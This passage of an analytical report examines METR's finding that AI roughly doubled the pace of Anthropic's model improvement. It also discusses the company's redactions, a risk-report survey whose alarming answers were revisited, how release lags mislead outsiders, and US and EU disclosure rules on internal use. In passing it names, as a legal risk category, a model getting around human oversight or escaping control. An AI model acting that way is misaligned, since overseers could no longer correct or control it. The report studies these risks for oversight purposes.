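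A permanent change of speed is also hard to tell from a single jump. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year, one unusually good model adds 6 points at once, and progress then returns to 15 points a year. A line drawn through the next twelve months could look much steeper than the old one even though the speed had not changed. Claude Mythos Preview might have been such a jump. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely, and adding them raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz.

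The result also depends on METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in those months, the later speedup would look large partly because the baseline was low. For example, 29 points a year is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 points a year, but only 1.6 times a baseline of 18.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable answer. They said they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

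| METR's figure | What it estimates | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with before | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same | Different assumptions in the analysis, such as how hard the tasks are |
| 1.4 | The same, with all developers' models included | No range reported |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | Overall speed of improvement on well-specified tasks | The team's judgement of all its evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |
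| About 80% | Share of the current acceleration due to AI | No range; METR calls it substantially uncertain |

METR had little reason to expect a result this high. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's figure could still be wrong, but these expectations make it less likely that the team simply found what it was looking for.

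It is unclear how far the finding applies to work that is harder to measure. A company can check whether a model has made a program run faster, but scoring the model's choice of research question is much harder. Models could improve twice as fast at the first kind of task and more slowly at the second.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may still have used more compute each year, but the increase was not steep enough to explain why its models began improving faster. A larger training run may have helped Mythos Preview, as Greenblatt guessed, but it can't explain the whole year's acceleration.

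The remaining possible causes are AI help, hiring, better ideas that people had without AI, and luck. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

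The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If the old speed is 1 and the new speed is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase of 1. Without that extra help, Anthropic would still be improving its models at 1.2 times the old speed, so the help would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). This leaves out any help researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025, because that is part of the old speed.

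AI still contributes mostly by helping human researchers. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try many more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon.

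Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker than a forecast that progress will accelerate, because a limit may not become visible until a company reaches it. Anthropic removed METR's details on bottlenecks from the public version.

### Why staff can feel 12 times faster when progress has only doubled

In October, Anthropic employees answered informal Slack polls about how much the company's best internal model sped up their work. They voted with emoji reactions, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A few answers of "100 times" can outweigh many answers of "3 times" in an average.

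Even if 12 is accurate, it doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because the polls asked about a person's own tasks, while METR estimated how fast the company's models were improving. Faster employees still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and many of those experiments produce nothing useful.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how large the difference could be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of this project and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra starts from the two main sources of progress, which are more training compute and better methods that get more out of the same compute. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double in speed.

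Suppose that compute and methods each used to provide half of all progress. Compute still provides 0.5, so methods have to provide 1.5, three times as much as before, for total progress to double from 1 to 2. If methods used to provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

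Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

speed of finding better methods = √(speed of labour × compute for experiments)

If the compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of the required improvement, or between 4 and 9 times. Redwood Research's formula, which gives labour slightly more weight and attributes a third of progress to bigger training runs, puts the required labour speedup at about 5 times.

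Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. When research goes faster, a company uses up its easy improvements sooner, and each later one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for this. At twice the pace they no longer do, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new speed. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up may need to be about 10 times after several months of faster progress, though it could be substantially more or less. That factor applies to all of a researcher's work, not only coding.

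Cotra finds it striking that 10 is so close to the 12 in the polls. The match is weak support for either number, because the polls would also be compatible with results quite different from METR's. Developers in METR's earlier trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and Anthropic's employees may be overestimating its benefits too. If their true speed-up is 5 rather than 12, progress could still have doubled under Redwood Research's formula.

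### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could say publicly that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

According to Bot Mutiny, the material that METR saw but could not describe includes:

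- key intermediate measurements
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly Anthropic's methods improve
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without giving away what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Despite the redactions, readers can see the AECI trend and how much it changes under other assumptions, but they can check much less of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause have been removed. The reasoning about bottlenecks has also been removed, and these two findings matter most for predicting whether the loop will speed up further.

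METR complained that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

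His argument has some force, because a description of which methods improved training the most would be valuable to a competitor, and a safety report that helped every company accelerate would be counterproductive. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the public sees its research, and it alone decided what to remove. METR, for its part, acknowledged that its willingness to criticise the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

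Publishing the full report might not have ended the uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Full publication would still have let outside experts test METR's interpretation against their own. Some commentators have called on Congress to obtain the unredacted report.

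### The February risk report and its survey

METR had already examined how Anthropic judges these risks. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

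METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the report's conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 1%, so that answer could not show that the chance was "very low".

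Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but people may be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also did not question the employees who had given reassuring answers.

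One of the five never directly answered the question again. In its summary of the original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no", and it expected the company to correct the report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. It described their answers as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended more neutral wording, more participants and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

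METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had set the wrong test. Research could speed up enormously without being fully automated if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. The November assessment later found a milder version of this, in which Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled even though AI could not yet carry out the most important parts of training by itself.

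METR accepted the February conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible claim that it had automated an important field of research. An unreleased model has no such record of use outside the company.

METR also suggested that Anthropic report better leading indicators, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time. By November METR had seen such estimates at Anthropic, but could not publish them. For the February review, METR had worked mostly from documents and written answers, and Anthropic had redacted nothing. METR learned far more during its eleven weeks in the autumn, but could publish a smaller share of what it learned.

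### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July 2026, on August 14, two days after METR's assessment began. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

In the public version, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one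 of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2," was consistent with the figure of 1.97, but it was a poor description of what Anthropic knew. A reader who saw only that wording might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

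The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that under the version in force since July, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

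METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration by the time the review came out.

METR's measurements don't quite settle whether the threshold has been met. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, doubling the average would not reach the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate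 of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

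## How far can public releases mislead an outside observer?

Someone who follows only public releases can get the speed of AI progress roughly right over several years. But they will notice a change of speed months late and will usually underestimate how good the best models already are. The size of these errors depends on how long companies hold models before releasing them, and on whether that delay is growing or shrinking.

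### What a lag does to the measured speed

Let C(t) be the capability of a company's best internal model at time t, in index points, and let L(t) be the lag. The best public model then has the capability

P(t) = C(t − L)

With a two-month lag, today's public model is as good as the best internal model of two months ago. Differentiating gives the speed of progress that the public sees:

P′(t) = C′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

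Here C′ is the speed of internal progress and L′ is how fast the lag is growing. If the lag is constant, L′ is zero, and an outsider measures the right speed, but with a delay equal to the lag.

If the lag grows by one month every six months, L′ is 1/6 and the measured speed is one-sixth below the true speed. Six months of launches cover only five months of the company's internal history, so internal progress of 30 points a year looks like 25. If the lag shrinks at the same rate, six months of launches cover seven months of internal history, and 30 points a year looks like 35.

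A shrinking lag between internal and public models can't make progress look faster than it is for long, because the lag can't fall below zero. Suppose public models seem to improve 1.9 times as fast as before while internal progress hasn't changed. The lag would have to shrink by 0.9 months every month, so even a six-month lag, the longest in the known cases, would be gone in less than seven months. Earlier launches alone therefore can't make the pace of progress appear doubled for a whole year.

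Over a whole period of steady internal progress, only the total change in the lag matters:

average public speed = internal speed × (1 − change in lag ÷ length of period)

The known lags run from six weeks to six months, a difference of about four and a half months. A change in lag that large would distort a one-year trend by more than a third, but a three-year trend by only an eighth.

### When internal progress doubles

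The next table uses invented numbers. A company's internal progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year on March 1, and the lag stays at two months.

| Date | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap | Public progress over the last two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 147.5 | 145.0 | 2.5 | 15 a year |
| March 1 | 150.0 | 147.5 | 2.5 | 15 a year |
| April 1 | 152.5 | 148.8 | 3.8 | 15 a year |
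| May 1 | 155.0 | 150.0 | 5.0 | 15 a year |
| June 1 | 157.5 | 152.5 | 5.0 | 22.5 a year |
| July 1 | 160.0 | 155.0 | 5.0 | 30 a year |

Outsiders see nothing unusual until May, but by then the gap between the public and internal scores has grown from 2.5 points to 5. An outsider who knows about the lag and adds the usual 2.5 points to the public score will still underestimate the internal score by 2.5 points on May 1.

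Outsiders won't recognise the change in May either, because test scores are noisy. From May, public models' scores rise above the old trend by 1.25 points a month. If outsiders need a 4-point departure to be convinced, they have to wait until August, more than five months after the change. Two of those months are due to the lag and the other three to the noise. Staff face the same noise, but they can start looking in March.

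### Other distortions

The formula treats progress as smooth, but models arrive in steps, and a company can release them unevenly. Suppose staff get a new model every three months, on January 1, April 1 and July 1, and each is 5 points better than the last. The company launches these three models on March 1, August 1 and September 1. Progress appears to be 12 points a year from March to August, then 60 points a year over the next month. Measured from the first launch to the last, it is 20 points a year, which is correct because the first and last models both launched two months after staff got them.

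Snapshots that the company never releases have a similar effect. If the company had skipped the August launch, outsiders would have seen a single 10-point jump and might have credited it to one breakthrough.

Sometimes the public gets a weaker version of a model, as customers did when Claude Fable 5's safeguards limited it in cybersecurity. If safeguards lower every release's score by the same amount, outsiders see lower scores but the same rate of progress. Adding new safeguards makes progress look slower than it is. For example, if a company improves its models by 15 points in six months and then adds safeguards that lower the public score by 3 points, public progress appears to be 24 points a year instead of 30.

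Companies can also get more out of the same weights by using more computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. That number is a rhetorical guess, but benchmark scores for a single agent are a poor guide to what thousands of agents can do together.

Finally, a benchmark's tasks can be too easy to measure a new model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes 50% of the time. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at around 40 hours, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. Both extrapolated from Anthropic's capability index. The longest task in METR's test at the time took about 30 hours,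 so the test could not have shown which estimate was closer.

### How big was the Mythos jump?

The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* refers to the difference between Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, and Mythos Preview, announced two months later. The essay's estimates, read by eye from Anthropic's chart, are about 153 points for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would take about six months.

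The figure of over eight months comes from a different calculation, which assumes the trend breaks at Opus 4.6. Progress after that break is 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the old rate, so two months at the new rate equal 8.6 months at the old one. If the trend instead breaks one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, progress rises only from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The slope after such a recent break depends on very few models, so one unusual score can change it greatly.

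The result also depends on when staff got each model. They had an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, but Anthropic hasn't published the date most of them got Opus 4.6. The next table shows how fast progress would have been under different guesses for that date, assuming the early version of Mythos Preview was equal to the one Anthropic announced.

| Assumed release lag of Opus 4.6 | Time between staff access to each model | Implied progress | Compared with 15.7 a year |
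|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 33 days | 88 points a year | 5.6 times |
| 6 weeks | 61 days | 48 points a year | 3.0 times |
| 3 months | 111 days | 26 points a year | 1.7 times |

The same 8 points can therefore look like a moderate acceleration or an extraordinary one. The choice of index also matters. Todd reports outside estimates that Mythos Preview was on trend on the original Epoch index, although on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two. A reader replied that both charts use Anthropic's data, and that the Epoch chart only converts the scores to make them comparable with those of OpenAI's and Google's models. Both findings can be true if Anthropic had been behind the industry and was catching up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also points to possible errors in the conversion, because one older model's score doesn't match its public value.

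### A shorter lag, a larger model or faster research

An outsider who saw the jump in April had at least three explanations to choose from.

The first possible explanation is that Anthropic announced this model sooner after finishing it than it had earlier models. This could explain only part of the jump. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend and reached partners six weeks after staff. To account for the whole jump, Anthropic's earlier models would need to have had lags of around six and a half months, longer than any known case.

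The second is that Mythos Preview was a bigger kind of model. According to leaked information, it belonged to a new tier called Capybara, above Opus. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company that makes an unusually large training run gets some of its future progress early, but it can't do this every few months.

The third explanation is that research had become faster. In the spring, Todd thought AI help was too small to explain the jump, and found a fluke, catching up or a one-off increase in compute more plausible. He also suggested that models might be learning general skills for long tasks, which would make scores on those tasks rise ever faster even if the pace of research stayed the same.

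These explanations are almost impossible to tell apart from one model, but they make different predictions about later ones:

| Explanation | Scores of later models, dated by staff access |
|---|---|
| Shorter lag | The old line continues without a jump |
| Larger model | One step up, then the old slope |
| Lasting acceleration | A steeper slope for model after model |

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was close to the old trend, which fits the second row. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace, but the internal models that METR added in November rule this out.

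The scores don't rule out a jump combined with an acceleration. In one of dprkay's several redrawings of METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the scores quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after staff got Mythos Preview, to allow time for better research tools to affect the next models. Both ratios are below METR's main estimate of 1.9 because the jump accounts for part of the rise.

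In another version of the chart, Opus models improve by 34.8 points a year and Mythos models by 27 to 29. dprkay suggests that the smaller Opus models are catching up by learning from the outputs of the larger Mythos models. If so, a customer who follows only Opus will see faster progress than Anthropic's best models are making, because catching up is easier than improving on the best models.

After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread, that the acceleration was not hidden. Anthropic's trend break in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, which includes no internal models. OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. That was when companies began training models to reason at length, and Epoch AI also found an acceleration around that time in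 several measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic merely got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

This is a serious alternative to the explanation that AI help caused the acceleration. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't use them to answer nostalgebraist. On the narrower question of speed, public data was a good guide. Outsiders could see that the trend in public scores had changed, though not why or how far ahead the internal models were.

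### METR's public time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known public measure of how fast AI agents are improving. METR gives a model software tasks that skilled people have also done, then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If internal models follow the same trend two months ahead, their time horizon is about 1.5 times as long, or 40 hours. With a three-month lead, it would be 48 hours.

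A changing lag distorts doubling times too. If the lag grew by a month every six months, a public doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to an internal one of 3.0 months.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. By November, growth had neither slowed nor visibly sped up, even though METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025.

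The two findings can both be right. The time horizons cover public models from all developers, and a trend line through several years of models moves little when only the last one changes. Changes to the tasks can also affect the trend as much as a changing lag. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, with no change in the models. Its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

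Time horizon estimates are also too noisy to show a change over a few months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another forum post, points out that the error ranges for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, though the newer model was obviously better.

Measurement adds a further delay. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR publishes the result only once the model is public. It added Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release. It added the early version of Mythos Preview on May 8, a month after the announcement and 73 days after staff got access, with a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Some models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no result. If analysts plot each model at its launch date, these delays don't change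 the slope of the trend, but outsiders see the trend later.

The trend applies mainly to tasks that a computer can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

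The release lag leads outsiders to underestimate companies' models, but public benchmarks can lead them to overestimate how well models do real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the figures OpenAI and Google report for tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress, far more than any plausible release lag.

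Naam's comparison is inexact because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and an agent that needs one correction counts as a failure there. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, while a company's own tasks may depend on things only its staff know. Still, an outsider judging how useful internal models are should worry more about what the benchmark measures than about the two-month lag.

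### System cards, company posts and research results

A system card gives a dated set of scores and occasionally the date staff got the model, as with Mythos Preview. The card normally comes out at launch, so outsiders can learn from it that a model existed earlier, but only after the fact. A card may also include news about other models. For example, Anthropic described its staff survey on Mythos Preview in the card for Opus 4.7. In April, Redwood Research called this survey approximately the only direct public evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

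Company posts can be more current. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), responding to a similar chart from OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. It is useful for comparing pretrained models, but it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a flat loss curve wouldn't mean that progress had stopped.

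The post also mentions an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) compares this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the public could use. The gap was therefore 6.9 points less than four weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. That is about as large as the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and larger than the average of 5 points that Brinton calculated for most of 2026.

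A commenter on Lifland's post noticed that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 appear to come from the same pretrained model. If so, Anthropic made Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with more post-training, which would explain how it could launch them only fifteen weeks after staff got Mythos Preview. An outsider who assumed each launch was a newly pretrained model would then have overestimated how often Anthropic pretrains.

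Companies also reveal unreleased models by publishing what the models have done. OpenAI did so on September 8, 2026, when it credited its Navier-Stokes solution to a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

The announcement shows that, by September 8 at the latest, OpenAI had a model that could find this solution. It probably had the model some time before, since the agents needed time to work on the problem. One solution also can't be placed on a trend, because outsiders don't know how many other problems the model failed to solve, or whether a public model could have found the solution with enough computing power.

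| Signal | What it can date | What it can't date |
|---|---|---|
| Public time horizons | Progress of released models over years | Changes over a few months; models still inside a company |
| System cards | The launch, and sometimes first staff access | Models without a card |
| Company posts | A latest possible date for a model or score | First staff access, unless the company gives it |
| Published research results | A latest possible date for a certain ability | When the model first had that ability |

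Companies choose when to send most of these signals, so a quiet month may mean that nothing happened or that a company kept its work private.

Even experts who follow this closely were surprised in November. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published new forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a probability below 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The group takes METR's findings to imply a speedup of 1.7 times. Afterwards, every forecaster in the group expected AI in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human researchers, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

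A two- or three-month lag is too short to explain such a large revision. Their model also required an estimate of how much AI was contributing to research, and public launches contain almost no information about that.

### Estimating internal progress from outside

An outsider can reduce these errors by dating each model from when most of the developer's staff could use it. If that date is unknown, the outsider can use a range instead. For Anthropic in 2026, a reasonable range is six to fifteen weeks before launch, with an outer limit of six months based on GPT-4.

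An outside observer should estimate speed and level separately, since the lag affects them differently. Suppose public models improved by 25 points in a year, during which the lag may have grown or shrunk by up to two months. The same improvement took 10 to 14 months internally, a rate of 21 to 30 points a year. If public models had improved at the same rate for three years, and the lag had still changed by no more than two months in total, the range would narrow to 24 to 26 points a year.

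On average, the gap between the scores of a company's best internal and best public models is its speed of internal progress multiplied by the release lag. In early December 2026, Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4. With progress of 22.5 to 29 points a year and a lag of six to fifteen weeks, its best internal model should have scored between about 182 and 188. A lag at the six-month limit would raise the top of that range to 194.

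Kaplan's figure of 186.3 falls inside the narrower range. It puts Anthropic's staff at least 6.9 points ahead of the public, or 2.9 months of progress at 29 points a year and 3.7 months at 22.5. This lead could occur whether progress is accelerating, steady or slowing, so it has to be reported alongside an estimate of speed, such as METR's 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

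## What must companies disclose about internal use?

No rule in California, New York or the EU clearly requires a company to tell the public when its researchers start using a new model. Knowing that date would help outsiders follow the self-improvement loop. California's law requires large developers to send a state agency regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but these summaries are confidential and don't cover the speed of research.

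### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Most of its requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Several parts of the law cover internal use (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, 2025).

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework explaining how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework describes procedures, so it need not mention any particular model.

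Every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the agency. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

Finally, the company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the company doesn't have to publish this report while only its staff have the model, even if it never releases it. The report must include the model's release date but need not include the date staff began using it, which would add one line.

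The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the agency learns. It covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps to make weapons, commits serious crimes without human supervision or escapes control. Faster research is not on the list, so a company could double its research speed and have nothing to report, unless it judged that this made one of the listed events more likely.

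New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has almost the same provisions on internal use as California's law, but Kwon and Casper point out a few differences. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with a state office before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. The state will therefore know which companies develop or operate frontier models there, but not which models they are running.

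California protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report concerns, while the RAISE Act has no equivalent. Employees know exactly when they got a new model, but California's protection usually wouldn't cover them for reporting that date, because it is meant for reports of danger.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three state laws may be short-lived. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws.

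### Does the EU's AI Act apply to internal use?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires more relevant disclosures than the American laws do. Companies that sign it must write a Model Report for each of their most capable models. As Pistillo notes, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI.

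The company must submit this report to the EU's AI Office when it places the model on the market. The deadline therefore depends on whether giving a model to staff counts as placing it on the market, and lawyers can argue this either way.

The AI Act has different rules for models and for the systems built from them. It applies to companies that put a system into service, including by supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a coding agent that a company gives to its European staff seems to be covered. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a first reading, the duties for models therefore begin at launch.

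Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that built it integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. Researchers rarely use a model without connecting it to the company's code and computers, so on this reading almost any serious research use would count. Pistillo adds that the European Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

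Companies' best counterargument comes from the same recital, which exempts a model used for purely internal processes if these are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but its scope could depend heavily on how "essential" is interpreted. A model that helps the legal department with contracts probably qualifies, but that is harder to argue for a model that writes the training code for the company's next product.

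Companies could also appeal to two exemptions for research. One covers research and testing before a system enters service, but Pistillo, like Kwon and Casper, thinks it stops applying once staff use the system for real work. The other covers models and systems developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately.

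He uses the EU's chemicals law to distinguish science from product development. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it counts scaling up production as product development. By analogy, training a model to study how deception arises would be science, but using an agent to improve the next commercial model would not. The comparison is sensible, but a court would not have to accept it.

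The Act is harder to enforce when the research happens outside Europe. A company could keep a new snapshot away from its European staff and do all the research in California. The Act also covers output "used in the Union", so Pistillo thinks it could still apply if the American team shared AI-generated research with European colleagues. Regulators would first have to find out about the sharing.

The argument that the disclosure rules cover internal use is stronger for AI research than for other internal uses. If the rules do cover research, a company would have to submit its Model Report around the time its staff started using the model, and the regulator would learn roughly when research use began. Otherwise, the regulator would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The public would not learn the date in either case.

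### The American voluntary framework

The US government's voluntary framework of June 2026 includes a review of up to 30 days just before a model's launch. By then, the company's staff may already have had access to the model for several weeks. If a company planned to keep a model internal, there would be no launch date to schedule the review around.

The administration has declined to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it mentions internal use. Prominent organisations from the left and right wrote a joint letter asking for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

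| Rules | Information on internal use | When it is due | Who sees it | Does it reveal when research use began? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework | Reviewed at least yearly | The public | No |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State officials | Not necessarily |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration | As in California; registration every two years | As in California | Not necessarily |
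| EU code of practice | Model Report, including use in developing other models | When the model is placed on the market | EU regulators | Roughly, if internal use counts |
| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | Unknown |

### How a model can slip through

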